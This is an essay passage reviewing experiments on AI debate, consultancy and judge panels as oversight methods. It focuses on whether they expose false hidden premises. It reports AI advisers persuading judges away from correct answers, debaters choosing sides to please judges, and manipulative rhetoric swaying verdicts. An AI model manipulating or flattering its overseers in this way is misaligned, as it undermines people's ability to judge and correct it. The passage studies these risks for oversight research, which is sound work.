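Nobody seems to have published such a test on arguments about AI risk. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment in *Confirmation bias*, with discouraging results. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got GPT-4's own list of points to verify. For a question about how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing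 but cry", the list began with the exact meaning of one Lojban verb, on which the answer depended.

People with the lists got 73% of the questions right, people without them got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Experts thought each list for a wrong answer contained at least one useful pointer, but often fewer than half of the six were useful. Still, the result suggests that pointing people to the question that matters doesn't help much if they can't answer it, so readers may misjudge a premise even when it is stated.

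### Two AI systems and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so training systems to win would also train them to be honest. Debate could also help expose hidden premises, since each side has an opponent looking for weaknesses. The method is still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols of this kind in production.

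Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested both on people with strong opinions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). From 650 candidates, they chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after a three-round exchange with one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate). They could ask questions during the exchange. The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

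In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, each person read one debate or questioned one adviser on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the debate or questioning.

| Study | Judges' starting belief | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
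| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | True general belief | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | False general belief | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |

In the COVID-19 study, final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Most of that gap came from the mainstream judges, whom a single adviser often talked out of correct answers. When the adviser was wrong and the judge had been right, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

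The sceptics also began nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general view of the pandemic had little effect on how well they judged these claims. For example, someone who rightly believes masks work may wrongly think homemade ones work at least as well as surgical ones. The study shows that debate helps people with strong opinions, but it hardly tests whether debate can overcome a false premise. Rahman and colleagues also used climate claims, but only with AI judges.

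Carro and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because the false general beliefs did lead people to wrong answers. Debate significantly raised overall accuracy, from 41% to 58%. People with false beliefs improved most, though the gain in that group of 45 was not statistically significant on its own. The single adviser barely changed accuracy but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

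The researchers also asked whether a debate about one detail would help people answer questions about another detail of the same subject. People answered 58% of these questions correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. A debate may therefore correct one answer without changing the belief behind it. Someone who learns that the United States banned supersonic airliners may still not conclude that such aircraft existed.

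The results for AI judges are mixed. When the judge's instructions included a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges with human-like profiles scored 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the studies differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew. Newer models might behave differently again, so it isn't safe to assume that an AI judge will catch a premise that came from its instructions or training.

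A short debate can also help when the model's answer is wrong. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with a language model's help, and first showed half of them the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but people who saw both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Those questions matter most, though, because a reviewer can only improve on the model's answers where the model is wrong.

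### When an opponent has a reason to speak up

Debaters who want to win over a judge can even choose their side to suit that judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favor. They were nevertheless more persuasive when they defended their own views, which gives some support to the idea that honest argument has an advantage. But another model, comparing arguments in pairs, rated those that went against the debater's own view higher in quality. Judges therefore can't treat a well-made argument as a sign that the debater believes it.

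Slanted presentation can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent, even though the other side could reply. Fewer than a third of the participants identified the slanted side, and those who did were less likely to choose it. The study included only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so the effects may be weaker in ordinary debates.

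An opponent who notices a hidden premise still has to decide whether to mention it. Suppose the judge is Ana, who is 97% confident in a system that has passed three independent safety tests and will approve anything above 70%. If the opponent persuades her that an unsafe system would pass each test half the time, instead of 30% of the time, her confidence falls only to

$$\frac{0.95^3}{0.95^3 + 0.5^3} \approx 0.87$$

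She still approves, so the opponent loses despite having exposed a real weakness. To win, the opponent would have to convince her that an unsafe system passes each test more than about 72% of the time. If another objection is more likely to succeed, a debater trained to win will use it instead of challenging the premise. A single sentence might be enough to win over a judge who already doubts the tests.

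An opponent therefore benefits from exposing a hidden premise only if the judge doesn't share it, or will give it up once the debate exposes it. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment often gave up a false belief, but the debaters could point to evidence such as the Concorde airliner. In a dispute about how future AI systems will generalise, neither side has comparable evidence. An opponent can also win by drawing attention to a true premise that the judge rejects.

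Rewarding debaters for how far they change the judge's confidence would help a little, because the opponent would get some credit for moving Ana from 97% to 87%. But it would also give the same credit for any other way of moving her that far.

Asking the two AI systems to cooperate removes the incentive to win but leaves a similar gap. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI advisers who start with different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, reconsider, and either agree or stay divided. Weaker AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method on expert-level questions, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree, then approximately

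$$P(\text{judge is right}) \approx P(\text{both advisers end up right}) + q\,P(\text{advisers stay divided})$$

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer 55% of the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and otherwise stay divided. A judge who can only guess between them will be right 67.5% of the time. In an ordinary debate the two sides never agree, so the same judge would be right only half the time.

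The improvement in this example comes entirely from the advisers, so the judge has to trust them. The researchers assume that the advisers are generally reliable and follow their instructions, and they define a crux as a point on which the advisers' arguments differ. Under that definition, a premise that both advisers share can't be a crux, however doubtful it is, and two copies of the same model will share many such premises.

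A more direct remedy is to choose judges who disagree about the premise. If one specialist in ten doubts it, a randomly chosen panel of seven has about a 52% chance of including a doubter, so the organisers should find one deliberately. They also have to keep the other judges from changing the doubter's mind. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answers, compared with 5% of majority judges. In panels that didn't have to reach a consensus, minority judges whose instructions contained the true belief gave up a correct answer more often than minority judges whose instructions contained the false belief adopted a correct answer.

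Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did better, improving from 58% to 64% during discussion. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of mixing models and mixing personas. Among people, the best results came from combining separate votes and giving more weight to confident judges. A vote would still hide an objection that only one judge raised. Before any discussion, each judge should therefore write down which premise the argument most depends on and whether they accept it. The panel should publish those answers with its verdict.
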